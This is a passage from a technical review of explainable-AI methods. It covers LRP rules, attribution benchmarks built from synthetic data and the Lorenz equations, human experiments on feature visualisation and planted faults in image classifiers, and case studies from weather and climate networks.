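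The α1β0 rule marked places with both positive and negative true contributions, and a reader could not tell which was which. The researchers found this when they tested the possible defence that the rule is only meant to show supporting evidence. Its correlations were systematically lower when they set the negative contributions to zero than when they kept them and ignored their signs.

When applied to the linear regression, the same rule marked only the inputs that raised the output. It mixed signs only in the network, which has hidden layers, like the small example network in which α1β0 gave x2 the wrong sign.

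The same three researchers examined convolutional networks in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, again starting with an idealised task with known attributions. They found the same loss of sign, and also pointed out that methods that multiply by the input give no relevance to inputs whose value is zero, even if the zero is important. For example, a network might calculate fire risk as 5 minus rainfall. On a dry day the output is 5, but gradient times input gives rainfall a score of zero and attributes the 5 to the bias. This is correct relative to a baseline of no rain, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the risk is higher than on an average day.

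### Errors in the network and errors in the method

At least part of the gap between a correlation of 0.8 and a perfect correlation with the truth comes from the network rather than the explanation methods. Occlusion is exact for an additively separable function, because setting xᵢ to zero removes Cᵢ(xᵢ) from the sum and changes nothing else. If the network had learned the formula perfectly, occlusion would have had a correlation of 1. It reached only about 0.8, so the network's function must have differed from the formula in ways that hardly affected its predictions.

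The linear regression is a clearer example because gradient times input is an exact attribution for a linear model. Its average correlation with the true contributions was still only about 0.55, because the model had learned the wrong function. Someone who knew only that score might have blamed the attribution method.

The basic rule's error probably comes partly from the network, as with occlusion, and partly from using the local slope where the function bends, but the two sources can't be separated neatly. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect correlation was impossible because the network only approximates the formula, but the network explains 99% of the variance, which might suggest a much closer match than 0.8.

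Correlated inputs help to explain how this can happen. Suppose the true function is x1 + x2, each input has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.995, as it might be for two neighbouring patches of ocean. A network could learn any of the functions in the table with almost no loss of accuracy. The last two columns show the contributions when both inputs are 2 and the output is 4:

| Learned function | Variance explained | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
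|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 2·x1 | 99.7% | 4 | 0 |
| 3·x1 - x2 | 99.0% | 6 | -2 |

A perfectly faithful method would produce a different map for each of these three networks. Two of the maps would disagree with the true function, and so be wrong about the ocean, even though they described their networks correctly. This matters most to scientists who use a network to learn about the climate, because they can't assume that another equally accurate network would give the same map.

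Krell and colleagues (2025) used synthetic experiments to study the effect of correlated inputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* when they say that correlations can make attributions unstable or ambiguous. They regard the experiments as an early sign that the effect is significant, although nobody has yet measured how much it distorts maps in realistic models of the Earth system.

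Adding up the attributions for groups of correlated inputs partly remedies this, but it produces a coarser map. In the table, x1 and x2 together contribute 4 in every row, so the total for the patch of ocean is stable even though the split between them varies. Higgs and colleagues recommend grouping correlated inputs for similar reasons.

It also helps to test the network separately from the map, because otherwise a mismatch between the map and the known answer could come from either the network or the method. In a synthetic problem, the experimenter can create inputs in which x1 and x2 differ and check whether the network still outputs x1 + x2. In the experiments with planted faults, the researchers did a similar check by testing the bird and dog classifier on empty backgrounds.

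### Reference explanations from the Lorenz equations

The additive formula leaves out interactions, which are common in weather. In their preprint of August 2026, Higgs and colleagues instead used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a very simple model of convection:

- dx/dt = 10(y - x)
- dy/dt = x(28 - z) - y
- dz/dt = xy - (8/3)z

The products xz and xy are interactions. Over time, the three values trace a path shaped like a butterfly, with two lobes. A small change in the starting state usually makes little difference to the forecast within a lobe, but near the centre it can determine which lobe the path enters next.

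The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, or 25 steps of the numerical solution. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Each forecast has three inputs and three outputs, so an explanation consists of nine scores.

They then derived three reference explanations from the equations, without using the network:

- The tangent-linear reference contains the slope of each output with respect to each input. Forecasters already use this calculation to trace how small errors grow. It corresponds to the plain gradient.
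- The state-weighted reference multiplies each slope by the value of the input, so it corresponds to gradient times input and LRP.
- The path-integrated reference averages the slopes between a baseline state and the actual state, then multiplies them by the distance between the two. It corresponds to integrated gradients and Shapley values.

The references can differ a great deal. For a simple illustration, take only the rate of change of y, at x = 5, y = 5 and z = 20. The rate is 5 × (28 - 20) - 5 = 35. With zero as the baseline, the three calculations give:

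| Input | Value | Slope | State-weighted | Path-integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 8 | 40 | 90 |
| y | 5 | -1 | -5 | -5 |
| z | 20 | -5 | -100 | -50 |
| Sum | | | -65 | 35 |

x ranks first by slope, but z ranks first in the state-weighted column. That column also has the wrong total, because it counts the product xz in full for both x and z. In a ReLU network with the same value and slopes at this point, the biases would have to account for the 100-unit difference. The path-integrated column splits the product equally between x and z and adds up to 35.

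All three columns follow from the equations, so the physics alone doesn't determine a single correct explanation. Higgs and colleagues accept this and treat each reference as the right answer only for methods that share its definition.

### Agreement between the methods and the references

The researchers applied seven explanation methods to the network, including three versions of LRP. The first version used the ε rule with ε = 0.1 in every layer. The other two replaced it in the penultimate layer, one with the γ rule and one with the α1β0 rule. Any difference between the three LRP results therefore comes from the rule used in that layer.

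That one layer changed the α1β0 result considerably. Over 500 states, with nine scores for each, the correlation with gradient times input was 0.95 for both the ε and γ versions but 0.68 for the α1β0 version. When the researchers ignored the signs, the correlations fell to 0.90 and 0.50. The difference would probably be larger in a network that used α1β0 throughout.

They used four measures to compare each method with the references:

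- Sign agreement is the share of scores that have the same sign as the reference, leaving out the quarter of reference scores closest to zero.
- Dominant-variable accuracy is how often the method and the reference identify the same input as the most important for an output. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
- Rank correlation compares the order of importance of the three inputs for each output.
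- Magnitude correlation compares the sizes of all the scores, ignoring their signs.

Magnitude correlation separated the methods most clearly. It was between 0.86 and 0.99 for methods compared with their matched reference, excluding α1β0, and between 0.19 and 0.33 with a mismatched one. Sign agreement was between 0.90 and 1.00 for matched references but still between 0.65 and 0.76 for mismatched ones, so a method can get many of the signs right while computing a different quantity from the reference. Higgs and colleagues advise reading all four measures together.

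A high score against a matched reference is limited evidence that an explanation method is good. Gradient times input and the state-weighted reference use the same formula, one with the network's slopes and the other with the true slopes. Their agreement shows that the network's slopes are close to the true ones, but it can't show that multiplying slopes by inputs is a good way to explain a forecast. The ε rule is closely related to gradient times input, so its score benefits from the same similarity.

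The low score of α1β0 shows that the rule can't stand in for gradient times input. It doesn't show how well the rule performs by its own definition, because α1β0 has its own baseline for each neuron and none of the three references uses those baselines. Still, the loss of opposing evidence is a good enough reason to follow the researchers' advice and avoid α1β0 when the output can be positive or negative. They say a rule favouring positive contributions may be useful for finding what drives an extreme event, such as heavy rainfall.

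The signs of the scores were especially informative. The correlation between the sensitivity methods and the group containing gradient times input and LRP was between -0.08 and 0.02 with signs, but reached 0.35 without them. Many studies add up absolute scores for simplicity, which here makes methods that measure different things look more alike. It can also hide which output an input affects. With Shapley values, y appeared to be the most important input overall, but most of its importance came from its effect on the forecast of z.

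### Poor explanations where forecasts were good

For each state, Higgs and colleagues also calculated an explanation error, defined as one minus the cosine between the method's nine scores and those of the reference. They compared this error with how unevenly the equations stretch small differences in the starting state. The stretching is more even in the lobes than in the unstable region between them, where differences grow much faster in one direction than in others.

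For six of the seven methods, the explanation error fell as the stretching became more uneven, with rank correlations between -0.46 and -0.80. The forecast error rose slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.23. The explanations therefore agreed least with the physics in the stable lobes, where the forecasts tended to be best.

The researchers' explanation is that small errors don't grow in a stable region, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. In the unstable region, wrong slopes would soon lead to a bad forecast, so training is more likely to correct them. Correlated inputs may also allow wrong slopes to persist. The states in each lobe lie close to a thin surface, so the training data contain little information about what would happen to a state away from it.

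This account is plausible and fits the synthetic climate problem, where a network that explained 99% of the variance had noticeably wrong contributions. But part of the pattern may come from the error measure. Suppose that each variable affects only its own forecast and that the true slopes are 10, 1 and 1. A network with slopes of 10, -1 and 1 has an explanation error of only 0.02, because the cosine depends almost entirely on the largest slope. If the true slopes are 1, 1 and 1 and the network has 1, -1 and 1, the error is 0.67. The same mistake in one slope raises the error far more where the stretching is even, so the lobes would look worse even if the network made equal mistakes everywhere.

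The relationship with forecast error is also fairly weak, so the results don't show that good forecasts usually have bad explanations. They better support the narrower conclusion that forecast accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned the right slopes, and that a correct forecast is not enough reason to trust a map as physics. The Lorenz system is also unusually easy, since its exact equations are known and it has only three variables. Nobody has yet tested whether operational weather networks show the same gap.

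## Experiments on optimised inputs

Researchers use an optimised input to represent what a unit responds to in general, so they have to test it against the network's behaviour on many other inputs. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people look at optimised inputs and then try to predict how a unit will respond to photographs, or to identify a fault planted in the network.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

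An optimised input strongly activates its target, but it may do so through different units in the earlier layers than a photograph would. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for this. If an optimised input for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do.

They applied the check to Inception-V1, the network also called GoogLeNet, and optimised inputs for the output units of 10 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Output units are convenient because the class each one should respond to is known. For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They did this for three kinds of pair:

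- Two photographs of the same class, which gives the highest similarity one could reasonably expect.
- Two photographs of different classes, which gives the similarity of unrelated images.
- A photograph and an optimised input for the same class.

They then rescaled the correlations so that pairs from the same class score 1 and pairs from different classes score 0. For example, if the correlation in a layer were 0.30 for same-class pairs, 0.20 for different-class pairs and 0.22 for the optimised inputs, the optimised inputs would score (0.22 - 0.20)/(0.30 - 0.20) = 0.2.

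The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So in most layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to optimised cats as they were to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised input may have different colours and edges from a photograph, but argue that it should match photographs in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts.

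To test whether the mismatch arises because optimised inputs are unlike the training data, the researchers recomputed the two photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than optimised inputs were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of data set therefore can't explain the mismatch, although optimised inputs may be further from the training data than NINCO is.

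The measure may exaggerate the mismatch because it compares activations position by position, across 802,816 values in the largest layer. Two images therefore need similar features in similar places to correlate highly. An optimised input with fragments of cat all over it would have a low correlation even if the network detected every fragment as usual. The rescaling can also magnify small differences, since the researchers kept every layer in which the two baselines differed by at least 0.01.

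Similar activations also don't show which units the output depends on. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compares activations layer by layer to see whether images altered according to an attribution map still follow the network's original computation. It also uses an intervention to test whether the output depends on the preserved activations. A similar test would make the check on optimised inputs more convincing.

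Passing the check would be weak evidence too. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. An optimised input showing a realistic cow on grass would pass, even though the unit ignores the cow. Real photographs pass almost by definition, so the check can't show that they explain a unit better than optimised inputs do.

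### What a maximum implies about other inputs

Even a perfect search finds only a unit's maximum. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(1 - |x - 2|) and another computes 1 - |x - 2|/10, for inputs between 0 and 4:

| Input x | Narrow unit | Broad unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |

Activation maximisation returns x = 2 for both the narrow and the broad unit, with an activation of 1, but their activations differ at every other input. The narrow unit responds only to inputs near 2, while the broad one responds strongly to all inputs.

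Knowing the minimum as well would distinguish these two units, but it isn't enough in general. Geirhos and colleagues consider a user who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. If the user guesses the midpoint for a new input, the error is never more than half the range, and they prove that no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error. The user can't even be sure whether the new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

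The proof uses pairs of simple functions, such as ReLU(2x - 1) and 1 - ReLU(1 - 2x) for x between 0 and 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, and neither falls as x rises. At x = 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction for this input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

The result holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimise their error, and for functions that only rise or only fall. It takes much stronger assumptions to make prediction possible:

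- If the unit is constant, its activation is the same for every input.
- If the unit is a straight-line function of a single input, two points determine the line.
- If the user knows a low enough limit on how steeply the activation can change, this can show whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the example, a maximum slope of 1 would leave only the function x, but a maximum slope of 2 allows both functions in the pair.

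The inputs that maximise and minimise a function may not identify it, even when the function is linear and has only two inputs. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x1 and 1 - x2 each have a maximum at (1, 0) and a minimum at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they give 1 and 0 respectively. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty might resolve this ambiguity. In the small network from the earlier sections, a squared-length penalty with λ = 0.5 gave the optimum (3, -1), which is also the slope of 3·x1 - x2. Such an optimum would fully determine the slope of a unit that is linear everywhere, but few units in a deep network are.

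The theorem doesn't show that predictions usually fail, because one badly wrong prediction is enough to break a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often training produces such units. The same reasoning applies to real examples, since two functions can share their ten strongest examples and still differ on inputs close to them. The case for preferring real examples to optimised inputs therefore has to come from experiments.

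### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can predict the activations of GoogLeNet's channels. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. One photograph came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom, which made the task easier.

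In the first experiment, 10 participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were optimised inputs and 92% of the time when they were real photographs. They were more confident with real photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with optimised inputs and 91% of the time with real photographs.

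Optimised inputs therefore give people information about a unit, but photographs, which the researchers included only as a simple baseline, give them more. Photographs may have an unfair advantage as reference images because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. This is a good answer for that purpose, but optimised inputs could still be better at finding responses that the available photographs don't reveal.

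Experience with neural networks made no significant difference to accuracy. Using channels hand-picked for their clear optimised inputs didn't help much either, which is some evidence that published examples aren't unusually good. The number and kind of reference images mattered more. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for optimised inputs and 73% for real photographs. Adding more images and examples of what the channel doesn't respond to improved both, so a publication that shows one optimised input per unit leaves out useful information.

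### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. If so, optimised inputs should be especially useful for predicting how the response changes when part of a photograph is covered. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the same network.

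The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a channel, made two copies of each, and covered a square of 90×90 pixels in each copy. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and, after excluding those who failed quality checks, analysed the answers of 50 people in each of five groups.

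People who saw optimised inputs were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no reference images. The other three kinds of reference image helped about as much, with scores between 66% and 67%. These were real photographs, real photographs blurred except for the most important patch, and a mixture of real photographs and optimised inputs.

Even compared with seeing no reference images, the benefit was small. A participant who knew nothing about the channel would have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants.

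The experiment is good evidence against a large causal advantage, but it would probably not detect a small one. A fixed square can't isolate an eye from the surrounding face very precisely, and in some pairs the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more.

### Larger and newer networks

Larger networks might be easier to understand if they have enough units to give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the task with two photographs on nine networks. They collected answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 units. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

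With real photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Optimised inputs were less helpful than real photographs for every network where the researchers tried both. They did not make optimised inputs for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method.

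Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its optimised inputs significantly more useful. This fits the idea that part of the problem is that the search exploits tiny, uncoordinated pixel changes. But real photographs were still far more helpful for that network.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to newer networks. Researchers had developed the search mainly on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues found that the older frequency-based method works poorly on many newer designs, so better optimised inputs might raise their scores. But this can't explain why larger networks were no easier to understand from real photographs.

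Making the task slightly harder affected accuracy much more than the choice of network did. The researchers replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy with optimised inputs fell almost to chance on both networks they tested, and accuracy with real photographs also fell sharply. They found no separate cluster of very high activations that would make the comparison unfair, so people had probably learned what a unit's most extreme images look like but not how the unit responds to slightly less extreme ones.

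Geirhos and colleagues used the human scores for 84 units to test their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to understand. They measured the angle between successive steps of the search, which should be small if a unit behaves almost linearly. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to be easier to understand, with a rank correlation of -0.36 between angle and score. But a broader measure of the search path's straightness had a correlation of only 0.02 with the scores, and the researchers treat the finding as very preliminary.

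Zimmermann and Brendel worked on all three human experiments and on the paper with the theorem, so the four sources are not independent. The 2023 experiment had a large sample and the researchers released the data, but a replication by another group would still be very useful.

### Searching for planted faults

Real examples can reveal a fault only if the collection contains an input that triggers it. Optimised inputs don't have this limitation, which makes fault-finding a fairer test of what they can add. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 image classifier. Each made the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appeared:

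| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch added to the image | A smiley face produces "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A texture applied to the image | Elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork produces "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers tested nine ways of synthesising inputs that could reveal the triggers, including two they had developed themselves. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the correct trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

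No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time on average. Combining the methods gave the best result, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. None of the methods worked for the textures.

Activation maximisation ranked among the best or the worst methods, depending on how the program represented the image. Maximising the score of the affected class worked well when a small network generated each pixel from its position, but poorly when the search adjusted the image's frequencies. Both searches had the same target, so the biases built into the search can determine whether a person finds the fault.

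Casper and colleagues also optimised inputs for ten hidden neurons that strongly supported the affected class, but these inputs were less helpful than those optimised for the class itself. The researchers suggest that several neurons together detect a trigger, and that each also responds to unrelated things. Someone looking for a fault in a particular output should probably start by optimising inputs for that output.

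The other successful methods were variations on adversarial examples. Two used an image generator to make a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into a photograph. Another searched for real images that the network represents similarly to such patches and kept the most effective ones, which are easier for people to name. The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but CLIP was less accurate and less consistent than the participants.

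Casper and colleagues gave saliency maps an easier task by applying 16 methods to images that already contained a patch. Even so, most had difficulty locating the patch better than an edge detector did. They conclude that synthesis achieves more with less information. That is plausible, but the scores aren't directly comparable, since the saliency score measures overlap with the patch and the synthesis score measures people's choices. A map that marked only the eyes of a smiley-face patch might be faithful and still score low.

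The success rates probably overstate how well people would do in practice. A user looking for an unknown fault has no list of eight options to choose from, and Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. They also caution that 12 faults and one survey design are a narrow basis for rejecting a method.

### Using optimised inputs for exploration

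Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised inputs for exploration but not for confirmation. An optimised image full of fur is a good reason to suspect that a unit responds to fur. A researcher could test this by replacing the fur in real photographs with another texture and measuring the activation. The same kind of test exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag, and its result doesn't depend on the penalties or priors used in the search.

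Zhu and Cangelosi point out that gradient ascent generally finds only a local maximum, so it is sensible to run the search from several starting points. But even a complete list of local maxima doesn't determine how the unit responds to inputs between them.

The most common advice is to pair optimised inputs with real examples, and Geirhos and colleagues repeat it. In the 2021 experiment, the mixed group saw five real photographs and four optimised inputs, but did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. The average score may miss the main benefit, which comes when the two kinds of image differ. If the real examples all show cows on grass and the optimised input shows only grass, the researcher has a reason to test an image of a cow on sand.

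*Probing the Probes* (2025) optimised images for directions in a layer's activations that represent concepts such as "cat", "boat" and "pool table", and found the images consistent with real examples of those concepts. This is some evidence that the search works, but the comparison was visual and covered six concepts, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

Single channels may also have been the wrong thing to test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that a network might encode a feature across many units, in which case no image could explain one unit well. *SALVE* instead optimises inputs for sparse-autoencoder features that it has identified as dominant for a class. The same two-photograph task could test whether people can predict the activations of these features more accurately than those of single channels, provided it includes photographs that produce less extreme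 activations.

None of these precautions is enough for an outside audit. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised inputs are misleading, while its behaviour on ordinary photographs hardly changes.

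## Case reports from weather, climate and precipitation models

The Lorenz equations and the synthetic benchmarks provide a reference for checking an LRP map. Observed weather has no such reference, so scientists usually check whether the map agrees with what meteorologists already know. The value of this check depends on whether an uninformative map would have agreed just as well.

### El Niño with both methods side by side

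Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, applied LRP and activation maximisation to the same network. It classified each month's global map of sea surface temperatures as El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific. The maps showed departures from the average temperature, with the long-term trend removed. The network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The researchers trained it on 654 months up to 1990, and it classified all 168 later months correctly.

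Activation maximisation started from a map of zeros and changed it step by step to reduce the network's loss, with the target set to an El Niño probability of 1. This is equivalent to maximising the logarithm of the class probability. The optimised input closely resembled the average of the 337 observed El Niño months in the tropical Pacific but differed in some other places, such as the Atlantic.

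The LRP analysis used a version of the α1β0 rule in the upper layers and the w² rule at the input. Each map was divided by its largest value, and the maps for all El Niño months were then averaged. Most of the relevance was in the tropical Pacific, with some in the North Pacific and little in the Atlantic. The optimised input from activation maximisation gives signed values in degrees, but it doesn't show which areas matter most. The LRP average does, and the low relevance it shows in the Atlantic is a reason not to read much into the optimised input's pattern there.

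LRP also distinguished between individual events. Warming was strongest in the eastern Pacific in 1998 and in the central Pacific in 1987, and the relevance moved accordingly, while the single optimised input merged the two types. Toms and colleagues then tracked the relevance at one central and one eastern point on the equator from 1968 to 2011. It shifted between the points as expected from published classifications of the events. This is the best independent check in the study, because other researchers had classified the events without using the network.

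The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. The w² rule ignores the input values, so each neuron in the first hidden layer spreads its relevance over the ocean in a fixed pattern, given by its squared weights. Every LRP map from this network is therefore a mixture of the same eight patterns in varying proportions. Suppose one neuron gives 80% of its relevance to the eastern Pacific and 20% to the central Pacific, and another gives 30% and 70%. If their relevances are 3 and 1, the east receives 2.7 and the centre 1.3. If they are 1 and 3, the east receives 1.7 and the centre 2.3.

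The optimised input is also a mixture of eight maps, because each gradient step from a zero map adds multiples of the same neurons' weights. An area with large weights tends to stand out in both pictures. Because both depend on the same weights, their agreement can't confirm that either method is faithful.

The labels provide a better reference, because Toms and colleagues defined El Niño by the Niño3.4 index, an average of sea surface temperature over a box in the east-central tropical Pacific. The box is part of the input, so relevance there is correct in the sense that these temperatures determine the label. A network could still have been just as accurate using correlated temperatures elsewhere.

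They also compared the network with a linear regression, which was right for only 81.5% of months, and concluded that nonlinearities mattered. But their regression calculated a separate coefficient for each grid point and then measured how well each month matched the resulting pattern. Averaging the temperatures in the Niño3.4 box is also linear and should get nearly every label right. The gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the task needed a nonlinear model.

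### Forecasting land temperature from the ocean

A second network of the same design had the harder task of predicting from ocean temperatures whether a location near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than average over a 60-day period. It was right 67% of the time when the middle of that period was 60 days ahead. Toms and colleagues trained it on about 18,000 daily samples, which they had interpolated from monthly ocean maps. The samples span fifty years, or only 600 months, so they provide far less independent evidence than 18,000 separate observations would.

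Toms and colleagues trained separate networks for different lead times. At leads of 120 and 180 days, the optimised input, LRP and linear regression all highlighted mainly the tropical Pacific. The North Pacific became more important to the network at 60 days, and was the main region when the ocean and land temperatures came from the same time, while the regression still highlighted the tropics. The researchers preferred the networks' results because earlier research had found that the North Pacific affects temperatures in western North America separately from the tropics, and because the networks were slightly more accurate than the regression at every lead.

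One of their networks used ocean temperatures from 60 days after the temperature on land. The North Pacific dominated its maps too, although later ocean temperatures can't have caused the earlier land temperature. The same winds may have affected both, or the ocean may have changed slowly. So the maps can be faithful to the network and agree with an established connection between two regions without showing the direction of cause and effect.

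Toms and colleagues chose an output and searched for the ocean state that would make the network most confident in it. The loss reduced in this search measures how far the network is from that chosen output, not its forecast error. For a network that forecasts temperature at a weather station, one could instead search for weather in which its forecasts are most accurate. The result might be a calm, persistent high-pressure system, because the weather hardly changes, even if no unit in the network responds strongly to high pressure. It would show when the network is reliable rather than what it detects. This search would also need some other estimate of the error, because a synthetic input has no observed outcome, and any flaws in that estimate would affect the result.

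### Estimating radar images from satellite data

In *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020) used more direct experiments to interpret a network called GREMLIN. They built GREMLIN to estimate what a weather radar would show in places without good radar coverage. It takes three infrared channels from a geostationary satellite and a map of lightning, and produces an image of the strongest radar echo above each point. The echo is measured in dBZ, a logarithmic scale on which heavier rain generally gives higher values.

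GREMLIN is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in three stages, then enlarges it in three more. The researchers trained it on 1,798 scenes of severe weather over the central and eastern United States and tested it on 448 later ones. Its typical error was 5.29 dBZ, and it explained 74% of the variance.

Infrared images mainly show the tops of clouds, so it wasn't obvious how the network could locate heavy rain underneath. The researchers first retrained it with less information. Without lightning data, and with filters that covered only one pixel at a time, the error for the strongest echoes was as high as 25 dBZ. Adding lightning data reduced it to 15 dBZ, and also including neighbouring pixels reduced it to 12 dBZ. Like the tests that retrain a network after removing pixels, these experiments can't show how the original network uses the data.

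Hilburn and colleagues applied LRP to a single output pixel close to strong lightning. In the lightning channel, relevance appeared only where there was lightning, partly because most LRP rules give no relevance to an input of zero. The relevance in the infrared channels was concentrated in the same places, which is more informative.

Hilburn and colleagues then set the whole lightning channel to zero and ran the same scene again. The relevance in the infrared channels moved to places where the cloud-top temperature changed sharply. They concluded that lightning determines which parts of the infrared image the network relies on, and that the network relies on sharp temperature changes when there is no lightning. They found the same behaviour in many other scenes and output pixels.

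The experiment removed lightning from the trained network's input. The network would have seen inputs without lightning in training, although rarely for such a strong storm. But the experiment measured the change in the LRP map, so its result still depends on LRP. If blurring the sharp edges had changed the estimated echo, that would have been independent evidence.

The last experiment comes close to providing that. Hilburn and colleagues drew artificial storms made of a wide, cold cloud top (the anvil) with a smaller, colder bulge where a strong updraft pushes through it. For a circular cloud, the shape of each part is

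T = exp(-(r² / 2S²)^p)

where r is the distance from the centre, S sets the size and p sets the sharpness of the edge. With p = 1 this is an ordinary bell curve. Between r² / 2S² = 0.5 and 1.5, it falls gradually from 0.61 to 0.22. With p = 8, it falls from nearly 1 to almost zero over the same distance.

The researchers tried thousands of combinations of size, shape, position and sharpness to find those that gave the strongest echo. This is a form of activation maximisation that can only produce storm-like images, so it needs no penalty against noise. The strongest responses came from clouds with very sharp edges and a small bulge near the edge of the anvil. The researchers also measured how the response changed with sharpness, which is more useful than a single optimised input. An echo of 35 dBZ required a sharpness p of at least 1 for the anvil, or about 8 for the bulge.

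Patterns that produced weak responses tended to look unlike real storms, which Hilburn and colleagues considered a good sign. They acknowledged that a cleverly constructed image might still fool the network. A search over individual pixels would be more likely to find such an image, because it isn't restricted to smooth clouds. Still, the artificial storms confirm without LRP that GREMLIN responds to sharp edges, so that conclusion is better supported than most in this field.

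### Extreme rainfall in the United States

In *Using Machine Learning to Analyze Physical Causes of Climate Change*, Davenport and Diffenbaugh (2021) trained a convolutional network to classify extreme precipitation events in the US Midwest and explained its decisions using LRP with the α1β0 rule. Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski report in a June 2026 preprint, *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors*, that Davenport and Diffenbaugh checked whether the areas of high relevance coincided with large-scale atmospheric waves, which are alternating regions of high and low pressure that steer storms.

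This is a reasonable check, but such a wave can extend across much of a continent, so many different maps would overlap with it. The α1β0 rule also makes it hard to tell which parts of the wave favoured extreme rain and which counted against it. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues object that such comparisons show only that a network uses plausible regions on average, and can't show whether an individual prediction depends on the right weather system.

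### Heavy rain in western Norway

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues therefore chose western Norway, where one kind of weather system causes most heavy rain. Cyclones, the large low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes, cross the North Atlantic and push moist air against the mountains. The researchers defined heavy rain as a daily average above 23.2 mm over the region, which happens on 5% of days.

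Their network receives maps of sea-level pressure and of the east-west and north-south winds about 1.5 km above the sea. The maps have 128 by 128 pixels, each 117 km wide. Four convolutional layers reduce the maps to an 8 by 8 grid, and two fully connected layers turn that grid into a probability of heavy rain for the same day and each of the next six. The data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The researchers trained the network on the years 1979 to 2008, tuned its settings on 2009 to 2016 and tested it on 2017 to 2024.

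The study measured the network's skill by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of heavy-rain warnings that prove correct, and recall is the share of heavy-rain days that receive a warning. Lowering the probability needed for a warning usually raises recall but lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off. A perfect network scores 1, and one that gives the same probability every day scores 0.05. This network scored 0.60 when it classified a day's rain from that same day's weather, which isn't forecasting. It scored 0.15 when forecasting three days ahead and 0.11 when forecasting six days ahead.

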